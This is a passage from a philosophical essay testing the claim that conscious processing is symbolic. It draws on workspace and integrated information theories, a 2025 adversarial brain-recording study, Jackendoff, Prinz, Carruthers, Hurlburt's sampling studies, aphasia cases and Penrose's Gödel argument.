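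This example doesn't depend on what the units represent, so whether a system uses symbols is irrelevant to whether it is conscious. If the theory is right, an integrated system can be conscious without manipulating any symbols, so Claim 3 is false.

Recurrent processing theory, associated with the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, is one of the biological theories of consciousness. It holds that a person consciously sees something when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, even if the information never reaches the systems for reasoning and speech. If so, a graded picture could be conscious without any symbol.

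Higher-order theories leave more room for symbols. According to the philosopher David Rosenthal, seeing red becomes conscious when the person also has the thought that they are seeing red. Such a thought seems to need concepts and a sentence-like structure. But Rosenthal thinks these higher-order thoughts are usually unconscious themselves. If they are symbolic, Claim 2 is false, and symbols produce conscious experience without being its content. Yang objects that monitoring one's own states is not enough for access, since the brain registers errors and uncertainty that the person cannot report.

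These disagreements matter for machines. In 2017, Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued that consciousness combines two kinds of processing, making information available to the whole system and monitoring oneself. A car with a low-fuel light has neither. The light comes on but nothing else changes, even if the car's navigation map shows a petrol station nearby. The three researchers thought that machines at the time mostly did what the human brain does unconsciously, and that a machine with both kinds of processing would behave as though it were conscious. Integrated information theorists can accept that it would behave this way but deny that it would have any experience. Even if Dehaene, Lau and Kouider are right, their argument does not support Claim 3, since neither kind of processing has to use symbols.

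### The 2025 adversarial test

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Dehaene and Tononi both took part in one reported by Ferrante and colleagues, in which neutral researchers collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letter-like shapes, which faced left, right or forwards and were shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Some participants were in brain scanners that measure blood flow, some were in scanners that measure magnetic fields, and 34 were patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

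The workspace theorists focused on the prefrontal cortex, and the integrated information theorists on the back of the brain.

| | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where is the content? | The prefrontal cortex carries the picture's category and orientation | The back of the brain carries them, and the prefrontal cortex adds nothing | Both carry the category, but orientation is clear only at the back |
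| How long does activity last? | Brief ignitions when the picture appears and disappears | As long as the picture stays | Prefrontal activity at the start but not the end; some lasting activity at the back |
| Which areas synchronise? | Prefrontal and category areas, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture stays | The planned measure supported neither; another found brief links of both kinds |

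Using the electrode recordings, a classifier could tell faces from objects with over 95 per cent accuracy from the back of the brain and about 70 per cent from the prefrontal cortex. Adding the prefrontal signals to those from the back of the brain did not improve accuracy. This is compatible with both theories, since a workspace might only broadcast what other areas supply.

None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded at both the start and the end of a picture in the way workspace theorists had predicted. People could see the picture vanish, so if ignition updates the contents of consciousness, it should have happened again then. The change was obvious, even if, as a defender could say, people had no reason to attend to it. The method was sensitive enough to find the predicted pattern in visual areas.

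Integrated information theory did better on duration, though only 25 of 657 electrodes at the back of the brain tracked how long the picture lasted. Its main failure was its prediction of lasting synchrony there, which the experiment did not find. Only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, so the experiment could have missed some synchrony, but recordings of the brain's magnetic fields did not show it either.

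The orientation result matters most for Claim 3. People saw which way each face was pointing, but there was little or no trace of this in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues suggest that this area may represent only part of conscious content, such as abstract categories. This resembles the loss of detail that Yang predicts, although Yang expects the loss to be sharper and to occur earlier, in the temporal lobe. If the prefrontal cortex holds categories while conscious experience also includes the angle of a face, then a symbolic workspace accounts for only part of what people are conscious of.

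The experiment tested proposals about where and when the relevant activity occurs. It did not directly test either theory's central idea, so theorists can revise those proposals and still keep the idea of broadcast or of integrated information. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that neither theory's central prediction survived intact and that workspace theorists have since published their own reading of the data. The orientation results are a problem for workspace theorists and also for higher-order theorists who think that the prefrontal cortex supplies the content of visual experience.

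The orientation result may also reflect the recording method. The electrodes and scanners measured the combined activity of many cells, so individual prefrontal neurons could still represent the angle of a face. Recording from single neurons is easier in animals, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in non-human primates and mice.

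## The reverse view: thought is unconscious and only its sensory forms are conscious

Workspace theorists hold that the brain's most abstract processing is conscious, but the linguist Ray Jackendoff argued that it is unconscious. In *Consciousness and the Computational Mind* (1987), he argued that people are aware only of middle levels of processing, such as the sounds of words and the visible surfaces of things, and not of the raw sensory signals below or the meanings and concepts above.

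### One sentence, level by level

One of Jackendoff's examples is the sentence "Joe jumped until the bell rang". According to his theory, a listener's brain builds several descriptions of the sentence, and the listener is aware of only one.

| Level | What the brain works out | Is the listener aware of it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound wave | How loudness and pitch change from moment to moment | No |
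| Speech sounds | Words, syllables and stress, as in "Joe JUMPED until the BELL rang" | Yes |
| Grammar | "Until the bell rang" is a phrase that goes with "jumped" | No |
| Meaning | Joe jumped many times, and the ringing marked the end of it | No |

Speakers do not regularly pause between words, but the listener hears six separate words. Awareness therefore begins above the sound wave.

The last row looks wrong because the listener knows that Joe jumped many times, but no word in the sentence means "many times". "Joe slept until the bell rang" describes one sleep, and "Joe jumped when the bell rang" describes one jump. According to Jackendoff, "until" marks the end of something ongoing. Sleeping goes on, but a jump is over at once, so the brain turns it into a series of jumps that the bell can end. English speakers do this without effort, though few could state the rule. Zawidzki (2012),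 in *A User's Guide to Thought and Meaning*, points out that this extends Chomsky's argument about grammar to meaning.

On this view, what people experience as understanding is the sound of the words plus a few feelings, such as the feeling that the words make sense. Jackendoff calls these feelings character tags. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists two more, which mark whether a sentence comes from outside or from the imagination, and whether it is the person's own speech or someone else's. Thinking in words works the same way. In Tufts Now's *Exploring the Thought Bubble* (2012), Jackendoff said that people experience a thought through the pronunciation of the words associated with it.

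He describes vision similarly. Someone looking at a mug is aware of the surfaces that face them. The brain also unconsciously represents the mug's whole shape, including the back.

In a lecture at Indiana University, Jackendoff argued that thought cannot depend on language because people can express the same thought in different languages, and babies and apes think without any language. *Unconscious gaps in Jackendoff's "How language helps us think"?* (1996) objects that the argument from translation is too simple, and that people might also use their own language unconsciously. Zawidzki objects that Jackendoff says the brain "links" and "matches" its descriptions but offers no evidence from psychology or neuroscience of how it does so, and may only be redescribing what people can do.

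If Jackendoff is right, Claims 2 and 3 are both false. The unconscious meanings he describes have parts, and the rule for "until" works for any brief action, including coughing and knocking. Inner speech does consist of symbols, because speech sounds are discrete and reusable. But hearing a string of symbols is not the same as operating on it, and the inferences happen unconsciously, at the level of meaning.

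McGinn, in *Consciousness and Language*, suggests why the language of thought might be unable to enter consciousness. Nobody can picture a triangle in general, only a triangle of some particular shape. Perhaps consciousness can contain only concrete things, and the symbols shared by all humans are too abstract. McGinn offers this as a possibility and does not know why it would be true.

### Prinz adds attention

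Middle-level processing is not enough for consciousness, since the brain can process things at that level without the person noticing them. In a well-known experiment, people watching a basketball often failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk across the court, though their visual areas probably registered the gorilla's surfaces.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz therefore added attention to Jackendoff's theory. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Conscious Brain*, he holds that consciousness occurs when, and only when, the brain combines a thing's properties as they appear from a particular point of view and makes the result available to working memory. Prinz calls this second step "attention". For example, a coin on a table looks like a narrow ellipse from a low chair. That view can become conscious, but the brain's knowledge that the coin is round from every angle does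 not.

Prinz's theory resembles workspace theory, because both make consciousness depend on access to a shared system. But workspace theorists allow abstract categories into that system, while Prinz allows only sensory views of things.

### Carruthers on decisions

Carruthers starts from workspace theory and reaches much the same conclusion as Jackendoff. His argument has four steps:

1. A mental state is conscious if the workspace makes it available throughout the mind.
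2. The workspace is working memory, and attention can keep only sensory content active there, such as images, remembered scenes and inner speech.
3. Beliefs, goals and decisions are abstract and have no sensory form.
4. Beliefs, goals and decisions are therefore never conscious.

In an essay for Oxford University Press, Carruthers describes a student trying to learn French vocabulary. Various images compete for attention without the student's awareness. The student unconsciously decides to attend to an image of a sandy beach and drifts into a daydream. Later, the goal of learning French wins the student's attention, and the student is annoyed at having wasted time. The student is conscious of the beach image and the annoyance, but not of the decisions to switch attention.

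Carruthers argues that when people hear themselves say "I'll do it now" in their heads, the sentence is only evidence of a decision, as it would be if someone else said it aloud, though they may think they are aware of deciding. *The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017) adds that the conclusion that decisions are unconscious does not depend on workspace theory. On a rival account, a state is conscious if the person knows about it without interpretation. Carruthers thinks people know their decisions only by interpreting their inner speech and images, so decisions would not be conscious on that account either.

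Carruthers's evidence is that people misread themselves. In 3:16 AM's *mind reader*, he says that people who write down their thoughts with their left hands are less confident in them than people who use their right hands, because shaky writing looks hesitant. Other people who read the statements make the same judgement. In Ayan's interview, *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought*, he adds that autism and schizophrenia affect people's understanding of both themselves and others, as one would expect if a single faculty were responsible for both. This evidence shows that people sometimes interpret themselves and get it wrong, but Carruthers's view requires the much stronger claim that they have no other way of knowing their thoughts. Shepherd's *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding* argues that he has not established this claim for decisions.

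A reader of the Oxford essay offered his own decision to post a comment as a counterexample. He had told his wife about the decision, remembered it the next day and taken pride in it, so it seemed as widely available as a conscious state should be. Carruthers answered that the decision had these effects only through something sensory, such as the inner sentence "I'll write something about that". The reader had already pointed out that people also see a volcano indirectly, by interpreting the light from it, and nobody concludes that they do not see it.

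Part of this dispute is about the word "conscious", but the second step of the argument is a factual claim, and the argument fails if working memory can hold abstract content. In Ferrante and colleagues' experiment, the prefrontal cortex, which many researchers associate with working memory, carried information about the categories of the pictures. Carruthers can reply that a category enters consciousness only as part of an image, as when someone sees a shape as a face. But this reply concedes something to Claim 3, because the image then contains something like a symbol.

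In column addition, as in the workspace account of 23 × 4, someone adding 27 and 45 is aware of the 12 and the carried 1 but not of what produced them. For Carruthers, though, the 12 and the 1 are only inner speech and images, and the decision to start with the units is unconscious too. On his view, even column addition, the best example of conscious symbol manipulation, is a series of conscious images produced by unconscious operations. The images still matter because they hold the 12 while the person works out what to do with it. Sackur and Dehaene's participants, who could not chain two operations on a digit they had not seen, may have lacked this support.

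### A word on the tip of the tongue

Sometimes people know what they want to say but cannot find the word. In 1966 the psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill produced this state by reading out definitions of rare words, such as "sextant", an instrument sailors use to measure the height of the sun. People who were stuck could often give the word's first letter or number of syllables.

Jackendoff's theory explains why the experience is so odd. The brain has the meaning but not the sound, and since only the sound would be conscious, the person feels that something is missing. But the person also knows that "compass" is wrong as soon as someone suggests it, which seems to require some awareness of the meaning. Jackendoff can say that the comparison is unconscious and that only a feeling of wrongness is conscious. This answer is consistent, but an opponent could treat any apparent awareness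 of meaning the same way, so the case does not help us choose between the two views.

### Thinking without words or images

The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has collected reports that contradict Jackendoff, Prinz and Carruthers more directly. *Unsymbolized thinking* (Hurlburt and Akhter, 2008) explains his method. People carry a beeper that goes off at random moments, typically six times a day, and make notes on what they were experiencing just before each beep. An interviewer questions them about the notes within 24 hours, and the procedure runs for about six days.

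In one report, a woman was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his truck. She knew exactly what she was wondering, but she experienced no words and no picture of Julio or either vehicle. Among 30 students chosen to represent a large university class, 22 per cent of the sampled moments included such a thought. Eight students reported none, and the highest figure for any student was 80 per cent.

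Carruthers thinks that these people are guessing without knowing it. One woman said that, when the beep came, she had been wordlessly wondering whether to buy a box of cereal, since she rarely ate breakfast and it was expensive. Anyone who saw her looking at the price and knew her habits could have guessed the same thing. He compares her to shoppers who tend to pick an item on the right from a row of identical ones, then say they chose it for its quality.

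Hurlburt and Akhter reply that people making up a plausible story would not say they had thought without words. Many participants believe at first that such thinking is impossible, and look embarrassed when they report it. They more often make the mistake of reporting inner speech, and withdraw the claim after more practice. People reporting inner speech also soon become sure of the exact words, whereas a woman who had wondered without words whether one internet service was cheaper than another phrased her thought slightly differently each time she described it.

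This is a good reply to the charge of guessing, but it does not rule out that the interviewers influenced the answers. Hurlburt and Akhter admit that they might have led some participants and that other laboratories need to repeat the work. Psychologists in Würzburg and at Cornell University had a similar dispute about a century ago. The Cornell group insisted that a careful observer would always find a faint image, and the two sides never agreed. Hurlburt and Akhter think both groups described the same experience and disagreed only about how to interpret it.

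If the reports are accurate, they count against Claim 3. The participants are conscious of a definite thought but experience no symbols in it. They also do not experience the thought in steps, since its subject and what they are thinking about the subject arrive together. A defender of Claim 3 could say that the thought depends on symbols outside the person's awareness, and Hurlburt and Akhter take no position on that. But unconscious symbol manipulation would refute Claim 2.

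Short bursts of inner speech raise a related problem. Someone who thinks "the keys!" may have realised that they left their keys in a café and must go back before it closes. *'What the…!' The role of inner speech in conscious thought* argues that Prinz and Carruthers struggle to account for such fragments. The words don't refer to the café or its closing time, so if the person is conscious of the whole realisation, they are conscious of more than the sound of the words.

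### Reasoning after the loss of language

In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported on a patient with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, who could still work out causes and recognise that another person held a false belief. The case is a counterexample to the idea that people reason in inner speech, because if they did, brain damage that destroyed their grammar should also destroy their reasoning.

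In 2005, Varley and her colleagues tested three men whose grammar was severely damaged. All three could still calculate and solve problems with brackets, even though brackets group numbers much as grammar groups words. For example, 12 ÷ (3 × 2) is 2, but 12 ÷ 3 × 2, worked from left to right, is 8.

These cases are unusual. *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia* notes that a high proportion of people with aphasia have substantial trouble with numbers. According to *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, people with global aphasia, which affects both speaking and understanding, have the most trouble. But a large stroke can damage neighbouring areas with different functions, so the two problems can occur together even if arithmetic does not use language. One person who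 calculates well without grammar is therefore better evidence about whether arithmetic depends on language than any number of people who have lost both abilities.

Arithmetic does seem to use language for some things. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient with Broca's aphasia, which mainly affects speech production, who was very poor at recalling arithmetic facts but excellent at working them out from others. For example, someone might not remember that 6 + 7 is 13 but work it out from 6 + 6.

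*Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* defends a larger role for language. It argues that people may use language internally even in picture tests, such as putting the scenes of a story in order, so passing a test without words does not prove that someone reasoned without language. This objection is weaker for patients who have little grammar left. But they had all learned arithmetic before their strokes, so their results cannot show whether a person could learn it without language.

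The patients' success supports Jackendoff's view that thought does not consist of words. It does not show that their reasoning was unconscious, because they were awake, could see the digits and may have pictured the intermediate results. So conscious symbol manipulation can probably continue without inner speech, which is a problem for Carruthers's earlier view, from 1996, that conscious thinking uses sentences of a natural language.

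### Pain, colour and a crowded scene

Claim 3 covers all conscious processing, not just thinking, so it includes the pain of a throbbing knee. The pain can gradually worsen without ever becoming a different item, and the person need not reason about it or do anything with it. A defender of the claim could say that "pain" and "left knee" are separate parts, since the same pain might be in the right knee. Pain would then have one feature of symbols, parts that can be recombined, but its intensity would still be graded.

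Colour raises a more precise problem. Imagine ten paint samples running from red to orange in such small steps that nobody can tell one from the next, although the first and last clearly differ. If samples that look the same produced the same symbol, samples 1 and 2 would share a symbol, as would 2 and 3, and so on up to 10. Samples 1 and 10 would then look the same, which they do not. A defender can reply that neighbouring samples produce different symbols and that the difference is too small to notice. But then people could not tell some of their own conscious symbols apart, which is hard to reconcile with each symbol having a discrete identity.

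Some theories of conscious thought also include mental images. *Coding dualism* defends the psychologist Allan Paivio's theory that people think in two codes, mental images and words. If that is right, Claim 3 describes only one of the two codes.

A crowded visual scene seems to contain far more than anyone could put into symbols at once. George Sperling tested this in 1960 by flashing 12 letters, in three rows of four, for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters but could name only four or five. Sperling then played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared, to tell people which row to report. They could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they did not know the row in advance, they must have had about nine of the 12 letters available for a moment.

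Block takes this as evidence that people experience more than they can report. Others reply that people consciously saw only a block of letter-like shapes, and that the details of a row became conscious when the tone drew attention to it. Carruthers has a similar view of scenes. He told Ayan that people probably take in only the gist of what is in front of them, "a sort of statistical summary". But such a summary, for example of how dense or bright a scene is, would itself be graded. Both interpretations therefore count against Claim 3, since people experience a detailed picture if Block is right and a rough one if he is wrong.

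### Counting only what people can report

A defender of Claim 3 can limit it to access consciousness. The claim would then cover reports such as "it hurts", "seven out of ten" or "orange", which are made of symbols, but not the particular feel of a pain or a shade.

This version of the claim leaves out the experiences that most people would mention first if asked what consciousness is. It also has trouble accounting for reports, because they need not be in words. People can turn a dial until a patch of light matches a colour they are looking at, or move a slider as their pain gets worse. These are deliberate reports of conscious content, and they are continuous. The restriction also doesn't answer Carruthers, whose argument is already about access consciousness. He thinks the contents available for report and reasoning are all sensory.

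The defender could insist that whatever guides a report is a symbol, but that would make Claim 3 true by definition, as counting "fairly sure" as a symbol does.

### Penrose: the unconscious as the algorithm

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose reverses the original claim in a different way. In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), he suggested that the brain's unconscious processing follows algorithms, step-by-step procedures that a computer could carry out, and that conscious understanding does not. He noted that this was almost the reverse of the view he usually heard, that conscious thought is orderly and the unconscious is mysterious.

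Graded networks that run on ordinary computers also follow algorithms, so Penrose could accept that unconscious processing is graded, and therefore accept Claim 2. His rejection of Claim 3 goes further than Jackendoff's or Carruthers's because he denies that any computation, symbolic or graded, could produce conscious understanding.

His main argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of a fixed set of starting assumptions and rules for deriving statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. The argument runs as follows:

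1. Suppose that a formal system, F, contains every method by which mathematicians can establish truths about whole numbers.
2. Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that amounts to "F cannot prove G".
3. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G. That is just what G says, so G is true.
4. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning and see that G is true.
5. They can therefore establish a truth that F cannot prove, which contradicts the first step.
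6. The same argument works against any system in place of F, so no algorithm contains all of mathematicians' understanding.

The standard reply is that the fourth step leaves out the "if" in the third. Mathematicians have shown only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that as well. Gödel also showed that F cannot prove its own consistency. So mathematicians do better than F only if they know that F is consistent. By the first step, F is their own reasoning, so they would have to know that it never leads to a contradiction. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection to an earlier version of the argument in 1960.

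People can believe their reasoning is consistent when it isn't. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a system that he thought was a secure foundation for arithmetic. In 1902, when the second volume of his work on it was about to appear, Bertrand Russell wrote to him that the system contained a contradiction.

Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such mistakes, and that he is concerned with what they could establish beyond doubt in principle. But even this ideal reasoning might follow an algorithm too long and complicated for anyone to recognise as their own. Nobody could then write down the right G or see that it was true. Penrose accepts that this is logically possible but finds it hard to believe that evolution would have given people such an algorithm.

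In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gave a new argument in which mathematicians suppose that they are a formal system F and reason about what would follow. Chalmers replied in 1995 that this version still assumes they know their own reasoning to be sound, meaning that it leads only to truths. He argued that this assumption produces a contradiction by itself, whether or not they are running an algorithm, so it must be rejected.

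People can be in the same position as F. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published an argument like Penrose's in 1961, and C. H. Whiteley replied with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. This does not show that everyone else has a kind of understanding that Lucas lacks.

None of the six steps mentions consciousness, but Penrose connects them to it by arguing that nobody can understand a proof without being aware of it. He discusses the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who was stepping onto a bus when the solution to a problem came to him, although he had not been consciously thinking about it. Penrose suggests that the unconscious mind proposes ideas and that conscious judgement decides which are right. But Poincaré reported that he felt certain at once and checked the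 proof only later. If that certainty was a judgement, he was no more aware of what produced it than an English speaker is of the rule for "until".
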